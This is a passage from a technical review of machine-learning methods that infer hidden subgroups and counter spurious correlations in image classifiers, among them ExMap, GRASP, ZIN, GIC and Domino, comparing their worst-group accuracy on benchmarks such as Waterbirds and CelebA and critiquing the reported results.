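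It is hard to judge from the published results whether GRASP protects accuracy against mislabelled images. The accuracies reported for GRASP and GEORGE on a deliberately corrupted Waterbirds match their accuracies on CivilComments to four decimals, so at least one set of numbers is probably a copying error. GRASP's ARI on Waterbirds is also 0.7453 both with and without the corruption, which altered 5% of the images or their labels. Zeng and colleagues expect outliers to be isolated, but 74 mislabelled landbirds, most of them on land, would resemble one another and could form their own dense cluster.

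Zeng and colleagues also note that shrinking the correctly classified images erases any structure among them, so GRASP can't reveal subgroups inside the majority.

### Heat maps of the pixels behind a prediction

Another way to drop irrelevant variation is to cluster explanations of the predictions. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, did this with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a network's output back to the pixels. LRP starts with the output score and hands it down layer by layer. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$ and neuron $i$ below it contributed $z_{ij}$ to its input, neuron $i$ receives

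$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

If a neuron has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, it passes 4 to the first and 2 to the second. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values of the heat map add up to the output score. In practice, small corrections keep the division stable.

If a network classifies a gull by the sea behind it, the heat map highlights the sea. The differences between a gull and a duck have little effect on the map as long as the network doesn't use them. But the map also depends on where things are in the picture, so a gull on the left and a gull on the right give different maps even if the network uses both birds in the same way. Chakraborty and colleagues tried shrinking the maps from 224 by 224 pixels to as little as 3 by 3, which blurs these differences in position and speeds up the clustering.

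ExMap then applies spectral clustering. It builds a graph in which similar heat maps have strong links, and computes the eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian matrix. If the graph has $k$ unconnected parts, exactly $k$ eigenvalues are zero, so a large jump after the $k$-th smallest eigenvalue suggests $k$ clusters. ExMap uses the largest jump among the ten smallest eigenvalues. Because a disconnected part adds a zero eigenvalue however small it is, this criterion depends less on group size than the k-means objective does. K-means worked almost as well on Waterbirds, though, with 92.5% worst-group accuracy against 92.6% for spectral clustering.

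ExMap clusters all classes together and then divides each cluster by class label, which did better than clustering each class separately. It uses the validation images, without their group labels, instead of the training images, and retrains only the network's last layer, on equal numbers of images from each inferred group. Chakraborty and colleagues applied the same procedure to GEORGE, which allows a useful comparison of what to cluster. The table shows worst-group accuracy. This version of Colored MNIST has two classes, and 99% of the images follow the colour correlation.

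| Dataset | ERM | Clusters of features (GEORGE) | Clusters of heat maps (ExMap) | True validation groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 76.8% | 91.7% | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 83.3% | 84.4% | 86.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 39.6% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 74.2% |
| UrbanCars, background as the only attribute | 55.6% | 69.1% | 71.4% | 77.5% |
| UrbanCars, object as the only attribute | 50.8% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 84.7% |

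Heat maps beat features on every dataset, but only by about 1 to 2 points. The paper's main comparison is between ExMap and GEORGE's much lower original results, and nearly all of that gap disappears here. Retraining the last layer accounts for some of the difference. On CelebA, the input to the clustering may also contribute, because this version of GEORGE clustered the features instead of the loss component.

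The Waterbirds row gives almost no evidence about the quality of the clusters. Each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water in the validation set, so retraining on equal numbers from each class balances the backgrounds whatever the clusters contain. Random clusters would have done about as well. CelebA is a better test because only 182 of the 3,056 blond faces in its validation set are men.

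Heat maps helped much more when UrbanCars had both of its spurious attributes. The next table shows how far accuracy on cars with an unusual background, an unusual object, or both differs from the average.

| Groups used to retrain the last layer | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | −8.2 | −14.2 | −69.0 |
| Clusters of features (GEORGE) | −7.0 | −15.4 | −63.4 |
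| Clusters of heat maps (ExMap) | −5.9 | −9.9 | −30.7 |
| True groups | −4.6 | −5.4 | −14.2 |

ExMap more than halved the accuracy loss on cars with both an unusual background and an unusual object beside them, while GEORGE barely changed it. The background and the object occupy different pixels, so a heat map can show reliance on each separately. When embeddings are clustered, the background, the object and all other variation together determine where the cluster centres fall. SPARE's reported loss on the same kind of car was smaller than ExMap's, at 8.9 points, but SPARE retrains the whole network.

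Chakraborty and colleagues also removed the backgrounds from the Waterbirds test images. Average accuracy fell to 78.5% with ExMap's clusters, 73.2% with GEORGE's and 44.2% for ERM. It fell to 64.7% with the true groups, although that classifier was about as accurate as ExMap's on the worst group of the unaltered images. The experiment therefore seems to measure more than reliance on the background, perhaps also how well the networks handle blank areas, which never occurred in training.

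*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* reruns ExMap on two more datasets. On U-MNIST, ExMap reached a worst-group accuracy of 96.7%, compared with 95.7% for GEORGE. On ISIC, it made no real difference. Its AUC on benign images without a patch was 0.923, compared with 0.922 for ERM.

### Where heat maps fall short

A heat map shows which pixels a network relied on, but not which property of those pixels mattered. A handwritten digit's shape and colour occupy the same pixels, so a network that uses colour and one that uses shape may produce similar maps. Consistent with this, ExMap's advantage over features on Colored MNIST was only 0.8 points. Attributes spread across the whole image, such as a colour cast on a photograph, pose the same problem. Chakraborty and colleagues mention a different failure, on pictures where people or other birds surround the bird to be classified.

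ExMap borrows its clustering from SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), a method that sorts a network's heat maps so that a person can see which decision strategies the network has learned. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, illustrate SpRAy on images of the digit 0, half of them red, in a dataset where all other digits are white. The heat maps form two clean clusters, one for zeros the network recognises by colour and one for zeros it recognises by shape. This case is easy because the split is even and the attribute is simple.

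Delzer and Bender's main experiments are much harder. Training data are scarce, and the spurious correlation is extremely strong in both the training and validation sets, so rare examples are nearly absent from both. They ran every correction method that needs group labels twice, once with true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. They conclude that SpRAy struggles with complex features and severe imbalance, and that the need for group labels hinders the practical use of many correction methods. The most consistent method in their comparison, counterfactual knowledge distillation, needs no group labels. It adds altered copies of training images to the data, and a person or another model can judge whether the change should affect the label.

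The two papers' findings are compatible. Only 94 of the 10,000 images in ExMap's Colored MNIST validation set had an unusual colour, yet ExMap's clusters came within 2 points of the true groups. The clustering therefore worked on rare groups when the attribute was as simple as colour. Delzer and Bender's finding concerns rare groups with complicated attributes, which is closer to what a hospital would face.

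Delzer and Bender suggest handling overlapping attributes by stopping LRP at a deeper layer instead of continuing to the pixels. Deeper layers often have separate channels for separate concepts, so two attributes that share the same pixels can still give different relevance patterns. This works only if the layer keeps the attributes apart, which brings back some of the difficulty of clustering an embedding. People also can't read these maps directly, so someone has to look at the images in each cluster to work out what they share.

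### Mistakes as the splitting rule

The simplest signal is whether the network got an image right. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* builds a classifier in the shape of a tree from it, which the paper calls a neural classification tree. Every training image starts at the node of its class. After each round of training, the method compares the node that the network predicts for the image with the node it was assigned, and moves the image according to

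$$\ell^{(t+1)}=2\,\ell^{(t)}+d^{(t)}$$

where $\ell^{(t)}$ is the image's node in round $t$, and $d^{(t)}$ is 0 if the prediction matched and 1 if it didn't. Suppose landbirds start at node 0 and waterbirds at node 1. A waterbird that the first round classifies correctly moves to node 2, the easy waterbird leaf, and one that it mistakes for a landbird moves to node 3, the hard one. From the second round on, an image can also count as a mistake when the network gets the class right but picks the wrong leaf.

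The first round lasts only one to three epochs, so that the network still gets the rare images wrong. Each later round adds a small classifier for every leaf, with more capacity for the hard leaves, and then trains the whole network. All leaves score a new image at once, and the highest score determines both its class and whether it counts as easy or hard, so no separate clustering step is needed.

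The paper shows when mistakes point to minority groups. Suppose the share of training images that follow the spurious correlation is $\rho$, and the first network predicts whatever the attribute suggests, except for a fraction $\epsilon$ of images where it departs from the attribute. It then misclassifies a fraction $\epsilon$ of the majority and $1-\epsilon$ of the minority. By Bayes' rule, the minority's share of all mistakes is

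$$P(\text{minority}\mid\text{mistake})=\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

In the terms used for clusters, this is the precision of the hard branch, and its recall is $1-\epsilon$.

| Share of images that follow the correlation | Departures from the attribute | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 98% | 72% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 50% |
| 95% | 20% | 80% | 17% |
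| 99.5% | 2% | 98% | 20% |

The paper reports the 72% precision and calls it a fourteenfold enrichment over the minority's 5% share of the data. The other rows show that precision falls as departures become more common. It drops to one half once they are as common as the minority, and at 20% departures the hard branch has high recall and low precision, like GEORGE's clusters on Waterbirds. The paper states that routing by difficulty depends on reliance and fails if the minority's features are also easy to learn.

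The next table shows how the trees sorted test images after the second round, averaged over five runs. The last column is an estimate of precision based on these shares and the group sizes in the training set. It assumes that every majority image that missed the easy leaf landed in the hard leaf of its class, so it is the lowest precision consistent with the published figures.

| Rare or badly served group | Share of the group in the hard leaf | Share of the majority in the easy leaf | Precision of the hard leaf, at least |
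|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 74.4% | 89.5% | 27% |
| Landbirds on water | 82.2% | 92.3% | 36% |
| CelebA, blond men | 73.3% | 74.2% | 15% |
| ISIC, benign without a patch | 47.3% | 99.7% | 99% |
| U-MNIST, the 8s | 71.4% | 86.4% | 6% |
| Colored MNIST, unusual colour | 83.7% | 98.7% | 24% |

The hard branches collect most of each rare group except in ISIC, and the paper describes them as consistently isolating minority groups. But at training proportions, most of the images in a hard leaf could still belong to the majority, so a user can't conclude that a face in the hard blond leaf is a man's.

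On accuracy, the trees are roughly level with ExMap. The table gives worst-group accuracy, and AUC for ISIC.

| Dataset | ERM | GEORGE | ExMap | Classification tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 92.5% | 88.0% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 84.4% | 86.1% |
| U-MNIST | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.7% | 93.7% |
| Colored MNIST, five classes | 0.0% | 76.4% | – | 72.9% |
| ISIC, benign without a patch | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 | 0.924 |

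GEORGE beats the tree on U-MNIST and Colored MNIST, and on U-MNIST the tree is no better than ERM. According to the paper, this is because ERM already classifies many of the 8s correctly, so mistakes don't separate them cleanly.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason for giving each leaf its own classifier, but the argument has a gap. It models an image as a spurious coordinate and a core coordinate, with Gaussian noise. In its numerical example, a linear classifier specialised for either easy or hard images misclassifies 1.3% of them, while the best single linear classifier misclassifies 15.9% of its worst group. The paper claims that separate leaves remove this difference of 14.6 points. But the specialist for hard images uses the background in the opposite way from the specialist for easy images, so it helps only if something has already identified the image as hard. When all four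 groups are equally common, the spurious coordinate carries no information about the class, so no classifier that sees only the image, linear or not, can get its average error below 15.9%, and its worst-group error is at least as high as its average.

### A stopping rule without group labels

The tree needs a rule for when to stop splitting. The method uses the pseudo worst-group accuracy (pWGA) described earlier, but always measures it on the second-round leaves, even in a deeper tree, so that each group stays large enough. It accepts round $t$ if

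$$\text{pWGA}^{(t)}\ \ge\ p^\star-1.96\sqrt{\frac{p^\star(1-p^\star)}{n}}$$

where $p^\star$ is the best value from earlier rounds and $n$ is the number of images in the worst leaf. Otherwise it stops and returns the round with the highest pWGA. With $p^\star$ at 82% and 150 images in the worst leaf, the rule tolerates a fall of about 6 points, which is roughly the size of chance variation.

On Waterbirds, the average pWGA fell from 82.1% in round two to 79.3% in round three, and the rule chose round two in three of five runs. On CelebA, a third round lowered true worst-group accuracy from 86.1% to 82.0%, and the rule chose round two in four of five runs. On ISIC, a third round did no harm, and the rule went to round three in four of five runs.

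The rule works only if pWGA ranks training checkpoints in the same order as true worst-group accuracy. The rank correlation between the two was 0.92 on CelebA, 0.90 on Colored MNIST, 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.71 on ISIC, but only 0.43 on U-MNIST. The method's settings were also chosen using pWGA, and some of them matter a lot. For example, changing the weight of an extra loss that keeps earlier rounds' classifiers accurate moved worst-group accuracy on CelebA between 68.5% and 86.1%.

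### Distance to the class averages

Li and colleagues use a signal that needs no predictions from the network's last layer. They observe that images tend to spread out in the embedding when a spurious feature influences them. As described earlier, they split each class by whether an image lies closer to its own class's average or to another's. The split depends on the sign of this difference:

$$d(x)=\lVert x-C_{\text{own}}\rVert^2-\lVert x-C_{\text{other}}\rVert^2$$

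A positive value means that the image lies closer to the other class. In their model with two balanced classes, $x$ consists of a spurious coordinate $Ba$, a core coordinate $y$ and noise, where $a$ and $y$ are each −1 or +1 and agree with probability $\rho$. The average of class $y$ is $(2\rho-1)By$ in the spurious coordinate, $y$ in the core coordinate and zero in the noise. The two averages are therefore exact opposites, and the squares cancel to leave

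$$d(x)=-4\left[(2\rho-1)B^2\,a\,y+1\right]$$

For the majority, $ay=1$ and the value is always negative. For the minority, $ay=-1$ and the value is positive once $(2\rho-1)B^2>1$, the threshold given earlier. The value doesn't depend on the noise. An advantage over k-means is that variation equally common in both classes, such as a bird's pose, doesn't move the averages apart and so can't compete with the spurious attribute.

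Half the difference between the two class averages is the average of $y\,x$, which is also the direction that the early linear model in SPARE's theory learns. Sorting images by the sign of $d$ therefore amounts to collecting that model's mistakes, so the method can be read as a mistake-based split that uses a very simple classifier.

It also inherits that model's sensitivity to overlap between the core and spurious vectors. Suppose 75% of the images follow the correlation and the spurious vector is 1.5 times as long as the core vector. If the two are perpendicular, the average minority image falls on the wrong side and the split works. If their cosine is −0.2, the overlap shifts the average minority image back to its own class's side and the split fails.

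The whole procedure has four steps.

1. Split each class by the sign of $d$, and leave out classes in which every image has the same sign.
2. Average the embeddings in each part, then take the midpoint of the two averages. In the model, this is the class average that unbiased data would have.
3. Learn a scale and a centre for each dimension of the embedding so that all images of a class move close to this midpoint, with a penalty on the scales.
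4. Train a new last layer on equal numbers of images from the two parts. From the deviating part, use only images that the rescaling has moved to the side of their own class.

In the model, the best scale is 0 for the spurious and noise coordinates and 1 for the core coordinate, so step 3 deletes the spurious attribute. But each dimension has only one scale, so if the bird and its background share dimensions in a real embedding, no choice of scales removes one and keeps the other. Entanglement therefore limits the correction here as well as the search for groups. The two do seem to be partly separated in practice, because discarding the dimensions with the smallest learned scales gave better accuracy on Waterbirds than discarding the same number at random.

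On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 72.6% for ERM, 87.9% with the rescaled features alone, 86.9% with balanced sampling alone and 91.4% with both. Most of the gain therefore comes from knowing the two parts, whichever correction uses them. Once the ERM network is trained, learning the scales and the new last layer takes seconds.

Li and colleagues also tested datasets beyond the usual image benchmarks. One was CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, for which they did not specify a spurious attribute beforehand. Worst-group accuracy there rose from 31.2% to 70.2%, close to the 74.5% of group DRO with true labels, but average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.9%. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.1% to 79.5%, well above group DRO's 69.9%. On MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it rose only from 68.1% to 73.1%.

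They also swapped the label and attribute on CelebA, making gender the label and hair colour the spurious attribute. This matters for methods that assume the spurious attribute is simpler than the label. Worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 92.4%, and average accuracy fell by 2.8 points. ERM had little trouble with this version, so there was not much to correct.

### When the network only partly relies on the attribute

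Mistakes, gradients and heat maps all stop helping to isolate the attribute if the last layer doesn't use it. Suppose the network is equally accurate on waterbirds on land and on water. Land images then make up 5% of its mistakes on waterbirds, the same share as in the whole class. The gradients scale both groups by similar errors, so clustering them can split the class by species instead of background, much as clustering the embeddings can. The heat maps put no relevance on the background. The distance to the class averages doesn't involve the last layer, so it can still reflect the background if the background is strong in the embedding and correlated with the label.

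Missing an attribute does little harm if the network ignores it, but is a bigger problem if the network partly relies on it. In the earlier illustration of overlap, with a cosine of −0.5 between the core and spurious vectors, the early network classified about 98% of the majority and 62% of the minority correctly. Its mistakes would include only 38% of the minority, and a little more than half of its mistakes would be majority images. The distance to the class averages gives the same result because it applies the same linear rule. Gradients could do somewhat better because they also use the content of the misclassified images, but the gradients of the 62% of the minority that the network classifies correctly would still shrink towards those of the majority.

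Memorisation also removes the signal, because a standard ERM network that has fitted every training image makes no mistakes on them and its gradients are close to zero for all of them. The classification tree avoids this by stopping its first round early, and GRASP by fitting a simple model to frozen features. ExMap and the method of Li and colleagues use validation images, which the network has not memorised. The Waterbirds validation set also helps them because 133 of its 1,199 images show waterbirds on land, compared with about 14 if it followed the training proportions.

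## Outside information that says which variation is spurious

A heat map can show that a network classifies birds by the water behind them, but only someone who knows that the task is to classify the birds themselves can tell that this is a mistake. Clustering has the same limit, because a class can divide along several real attributes, and the training images and labels don't show which of those attributes will stop predicting the label on new data.

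Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a thought experiment in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*. Suppose every training photograph shows either a waterbird on water, with label 0, or a landbird on land, with label 1. If the task changes to recognising backgrounds, with 0 for water and 1 for land, every image and label stays the same, but the background becomes the core feature and the bird becomes the spurious attribute. An algorithm given only the images and labels must therefore produce the same network for both tasks.

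The tie between bird and background is not exact in the real Waterbirds data, where the bird matches the label on every image and the background matches it on only 95%. Someone who assumes that the core feature determines the label without error could therefore identify the bird as the core feature, but this doesn't work when labels are noisy.

### One dataset, two processes

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with noisy labels in which every combination of attributes occurs, but the data still don't determine which attribute is spurious. Each image shows a digit with one of two shapes in one of two colours, and has one of two labels.

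| Shape matches label | Colour matches label | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

Shape therefore matches the label 75% of the time, and colour 85%. Two different processes produce this table. In the first, the shape determines the label except for random errors in 25% of cases, and the colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. In the second, the colour determines the label except for errors in 15% of cases, and the shape agrees with the label 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. If the halves are pooled without a record of which image came from which, the two processes produce the same data.

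Clustering returns the same groups in both cases, but the two cases need opposite corrections. Suppose a method splits each class by colour and gives both parts equal weight. Colour then agrees with the label half the time and shape still agrees 75% of the time, so the new network relies on shape. This is correct for the first process, but for the second it means the network relies on the spurious attribute instead of the core feature. Splitting each class by both attributes and weighting the four parts equally doesn't work either, because neither attribute then predicts the label. This problem is worse than the split into gulls and ducks, which only wasted a cluster, because here the core feature varies within a class and a clustering algorithm can split on it.

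Lin and colleagues built both versions from handwritten digits. In their test sets, the spurious attribute agrees with the label only 10% of the time. They compared ordinary training with EIIL and with LfF ("learning from failure"), which gives more weight to examples that a shallow network gets wrong. They also ran invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. The environments here are the two halves of the data, and IRM requires a label for which half each image came from.

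| Method | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| IRM with the true halves | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM trained on the core feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL scores 53 points higher than ERM when shape is the core feature and 62 points lower when colour is. Only IRM does well in both cases.

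### The impossibility result

Theorem 1 of Lin and colleagues generalises the example. They assume that the input scrambles core features $X_v$ and spurious features $X_s$ together without losing information, and that the data come from several environments without environment labels. They define the core features as the direct causes of the label, because the label's dependence on its causes stays the same when other things change. For any such joint distribution $P(X,Y)$, a second pair $X_v'$ and $X_s'$ generates the same distribution, but $X_v'$ includes some of the spurious features. The only further condition is $P(X_s,Y)\neq0$, which is very weak.

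The result is about the distribution, so neither more images of the same kind nor a better clustering algorithm helps. An algorithm could still recover the groups, but the distribution doesn't determine which attribute should lose its influence. The theorem doesn't cover a pretrained encoder because the encoder adds information from other data, though that information may point to the wrong attribute.

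Lin and colleagues attribute the success of existing methods to assumptions about the data. EIIL, LfF and JTT, for instance, are based on the assumption that the first network relies heavily on the spurious attribute. SPARE is based on a similar assumption, that the spurious attribute is the simpler one to learn. These assumptions fit the standard benchmarks well, partly because researchers chose datasets on which ERM fails. In the version of the digits where colour is the core feature, ERM mostly relies on colour, so correcting its mistakes makes things worse.

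### A variable recorded alongside the data

The first way to break the tie is to use something that someone recorded with each example, such as the date, the location of a satellite image or other metadata. Lin and colleagues call this variable $Z$ and use it to reconstruct the missing environments. Their method, also called ZIN, learns a function $\rho$ that assigns each example to $K$ environments on the basis of $Z$ alone, and trains a feature extractor $\Phi$ and a classifier $\omega$ with the objective

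$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\{\omega_k\}}\ R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi)-R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big]$$

$R$ is the average loss over all the data, $R_k$ is the part from environment $k$, and $\omega_k$ is a classifier fitted only to that environment. If $\omega_k$ has a lower loss there than the shared classifier, the features predict the label differently in different environments, and the bracket is positive. Maximizing over $\rho$ searches for the assignment that makes this instability largest.

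In the digits example, suppose shape is the core feature and $Z$ reveals which half of the data an image came from. A classifier that uses both shape and colour has an average log loss of about 0.354, against 0.562 for one that uses only shape, so ERM selects the first. But the link between colour and label differs between the halves, which gives the first classifier a penalty of about 0.0085, while the shape classifier has none. The shape classifier therefore has the lower objective only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 24. The penalty is small because colour agrees with the label at similar rates in the two halves, 80% and 90%, and it would be smaller still if $Z$ separated the environments less cleanly.

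The result depends on the quality of $Z$. If $Z$ is a coin flip, every environment has the same mix of images, the penalty is zero for all features and the method reduces to ERM. If $Z$ marks a period when the annotators made more errors, the link between shape and label changes too, so the penalty also falls on the core feature. Lin and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions on $Z$ for finding the invariant features in a fairly general setting. In their experiments, ZIN did better than EIIL and about as well as IRM with the true environments. The variable is often readily available, but someone has to judge whether the spurious feature's link to the label changes with it while the core feature's link stays the same.

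### Data in which the groups are mixed differently

A second dataset can replace the recorded variable. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, propose GIC, which compares the training set with "comparison data" whose groups occur in different proportions. In place of a clustering algorithm, GIC trains a one-layer classifier on frozen embeddings to output a guess $\hat a$ at the spurious attribute:

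$$\min\ H(y,\hat a)-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y\mid\hat a)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{comp}}(y\mid\hat a)\big)$$

The cross-entropy $H$ rewards guesses that predict the label in the training set. The second term rewards guesses whose link to the label differs between the two datasets. KL measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero if they are identical. Such a classifier must be able to read the attribute linearly, but the attribute doesn't have to form a dense region with a gap around it.

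Waterbirds makes a good example because its validation set is balanced. In the training set, waterbirds appear in 85% of the images with a water background and 1.6% of those with a land background. Both shares are about 22% in the validation set. An image of a waterbird has the label "waterbird" in both sets. By the training and validation counts, guessing the background gives a cross-entropy of about 0.17 and a divergence of about 0.37, while both are zero for guessing the bird. Guessing the background therefore scores better once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.45, and Han and Zou set it to 10 for this dataset.

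If the comparison data have no labels, GIC compares the distributions of embeddings, $P(z\mid\hat a)$, instead of the distributions of labels. Han and Zou prove that this gives a lower bound on the original term if images from the same group look alike in both datasets and the guess and the label are independent given the embedding.

The table shows worst-group accuracy. The GIC rows and the last row use the same retraining method, which blends pairs of examples that share either the class or the attribute, but not both. CivilComments is the set of online comments also used to test GRASP.

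| Method | Two-class Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 3.4% | 62.6% | 47.7% | 58.6% |
| EIIL | 65.5% | 77.2% | 81.7% | 67.0% |
| JTT | 67.3% | 83.8% | 81.5% | 69.3% |
| GIC, labelled comparison data | 72.2% | 86.3% | 89.4% | 72.5% |
| GIC, unlabelled comparison data | 71.7% | 85.4% | 89.5% | 72.3% |
| Blending with true groups | 73.3% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

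With labelled comparison data, GIC's worst-group accuracy is within 3 points of that achieved with the true groups on all four datasets, but much of the gain comes from the blending. Blending with groups inferred from an ordinary network's predictions reached 82.1% on Waterbirds and 80.6% on CelebA, so GIC's better groups add about 4 and 9 points. Han and Zou also used the validation set's group labels to decide when to stop the final training. Without those labels, worst-group accuracy with labelled comparison data fell to 80.1% on Waterbirds and 86.9% on CelebA.

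CelebA is puzzling because its training and validation sets have almost the same mix of groups. Men make up 5.7% of the blond faces in one and 6.0% in the other, so the second term has hardly any difference to detect. When Han and Zou changed the mix in the validation set in four steps, worst-group accuracy rose as the difference grew. With practically no difference, GIC still beat ERM, but its results varied more between runs. Han and Zou explain that the second term then favours neither attribute, and that the classifier tends to learn the spurious one first. In that case GIC again relies on an assumption about how networks learn.

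The same caution applies to comparison data made from the training set. Han and Zou made such data by sampling equal numbers of images that an ERM network classified correctly and incorrectly. On Colored MNIST, this gave 72.2%, the same result as using validation data. But this method adds no outside information, so if it succeeds on one of the two digit datasets of Lin and colleagues, it must fail on the other. On Waterbirds and CelebA, Han and Zou first mixed the training and validation sets, so those tests did include new data.

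The attribute GIC infers can also differ from the one annotators labeled. On CelebA, 91.7% of the faces it assigned to the wrong gender were women it labeled as men, typically women with short hair. Han and Zou argue that this helps blending, because a short-haired woman breaks the link between blond hair and long hair. It hurts methods that sample from the inferred groups, because the "blond men" group then includes many women.

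Once the embeddings exist, GIC's classifier takes only one minute on Waterbirds and about nine on CelebA. Getting the comparison data is harder. On Colored MNIST, 10 to 1,000 labelled images gave much worse results than 3,000 to 10,000 unlabelled ones.

### Attribute labels for some of the groups

Sometimes the spurious attribute is recorded, but whole groups are missing from the labelled data. *Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching* (Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues, 2022) studies this case using an additional unlabelled "deployment set" that contains every group. In its simplest example, the labelled images show green 2s, purple 2s and green 4s, but no purple 4s.

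The method first sorts the deployment set into one cluster for each combination of class and attribute, using the labelled images to supervise the clusters whose combinations they contain. It then draws balanced sets of images from the clusters and trains an encoder to make them indistinguishable from sets of labelled images. In the example of coloured digits, the deployment sets contain purple 4s and the labelled sets don't, so the encoder can remove the difference only by discarding colour. A separate loss term ensures that the digit can still be identified from the encoding.

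| Dataset | Missing from the labelled data | Clustering accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Green and purple 2s and 4s | Purple 4s | 96% |
| Green and purple 2s and 4s | All purple digits | 88% |
| Adult Income, a table of census records | Women with a high income | 69.7% |
| Adult Income | All women | 60.4% |
| CelebA, smiling and gender | One of the four combinations | About 60% on the missing combination |

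The clusters are good for digits, where colour is simple, and much worse for faces and census records, even though the method is given the attribute to look for and the number of clusters. On the digits without purple 4s, balancing by cluster kept accuracy on the worst subgroup at around 95% or higher, while the baselines did no better than chance on the subgroup with the missing combination. On CelebA, clustering often gave worse results than drawing deployment images at random, because the four combinations are fairly balanced there.

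When the labelled data contain no purple digits, the labels no longer identify the attribute. Green 2s and purple 4s can form one factor, and purple 2s and green 4s the other. This solution fits the labels and the deployment set as well as the intended one does. Kehrenberg and colleagues write that only networks' bias toward simple solutions guards against it. Some of their 30 runs ended in this solution, so their results varied widely.

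They also adapted GEORGE to this setting by giving its clustering step two outputs, one for the class and one for the attribute, so that class labels carry over to the deployment set. The adapted version generally beat ERM on CelebA, but it failed badly in one of five runs for three of the four missing combinations. They note that the original GEORGE has "nothing to guide the clustering towards discovering the subgroups of interest" except the assumption that these subgroups are the most salient.

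Partial labels don't solve the problem of choosing the number of clusters. With six or eight clusters instead of four on the digits, the extra clusters mostly divided up the images missing from the labelled set. Sampling equally from every cluster then drew too many of these images, and the method performed worse. The approach therefore needs an attribute label for each training example, an unlabelled set that includes every group, and knowledge of how many groups there are.

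### The broader category

Liu and colleagues use information that is easier to obtain, the "superclass", which is the broader category that the classes belong to. In their thought experiment, the superclass is "bird" for one task and "background" for the other, and the labels 0 and 1 don't include this information.

SupER uses CLIP to map the image regions that match a prompt such as "a bird". It uses the complement of that map for the rest of the image, because CLIP handles negative prompts poorly. SupER then encodes each image as a vector and splits the vector into a relevant and an irrelevant part. It trains one classifier on each part and penalizes differences between each classifier's heat map and the corresponding CLIP map. At test time, it predicts using only the classifier trained on the relevant part.

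CLIP has its own biases and may associate gulls with the sea. Liu and colleagues argue that this matters less here because every image gets the same prompt, which therefore can't favour one class over another.

They also prove, for a linear model, that it is best in the worst case to discard features unrelated to the superclass and to use as many of the related ones as possible. A simplified version shows why. Take two features $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ with variance one, a correlation of 0.95 in training and none at test time, and let the label depend only on $Z_1$, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Least squares with $Z_1$ alone has an expected excess test error of about $\sigma^2/n$. Adding $Z_2$ raises it to

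$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-0.95^2)}\approx\frac{20\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

because the two features are hard to tell apart in training. If one knows that $Z_2$ is irrelevant, dropping it reduces the excess error about twentyfold. But if one doesn't know which feature matters, keeping only the wrong one leaves an error that doesn't shrink with more data, so it is safer to keep both.

Liu and colleagues report that SupER significantly outperforms strong baselines, especially when new groups appear at test time, and clearly improves on CLIP. It needs no image annotations, but someone has to name the superclass and CLIP has to be able to find it in the image. The method should work well for separating a bird from its background or a lesion from a coloured patch beside it. It should help less with separating a digit's shape from its colour, for the same reason that heat maps work less well there.

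### Naming the attribute in words

An expert looking at a cluster of waterbird images with land backgrounds can usually tell that the background shouldn't matter. Image-text embeddings can make that judgement easier by providing a way to describe a cluster's content in words. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) designed *Domino* for this purpose. Its clustering step resembles the mixture model described earlier for medical images, but also takes the true labels into account. Domino then describes each cluster using the text encoder of an image-text model such as CLIP.

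Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a classifier and one or more known weak spots. The weak spots came from rare subclasses that made up 1% to 10% of a class, correlations between the label and another attribute, or mislabelled examples. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino identified the weak spot in 36% of the settings and named it exactly in 35%, while earlier methods identified it in at most 23%.

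These figures overstate how useful the clusters are for retraining. The score is the share of a cluster's ten highest-ranked images that belong to the weak spot, so a cluster could score perfectly with only ten of the 56 waterbirds on land. Ten images are enough to recognise the problem, but a retraining method needs the other 46 as well. The description also doesn't indicate whether the attribute is spurious, so a person still has to decide that "on land" is a shortcut and "gull" is not, though only once per cluster instead of once per image.

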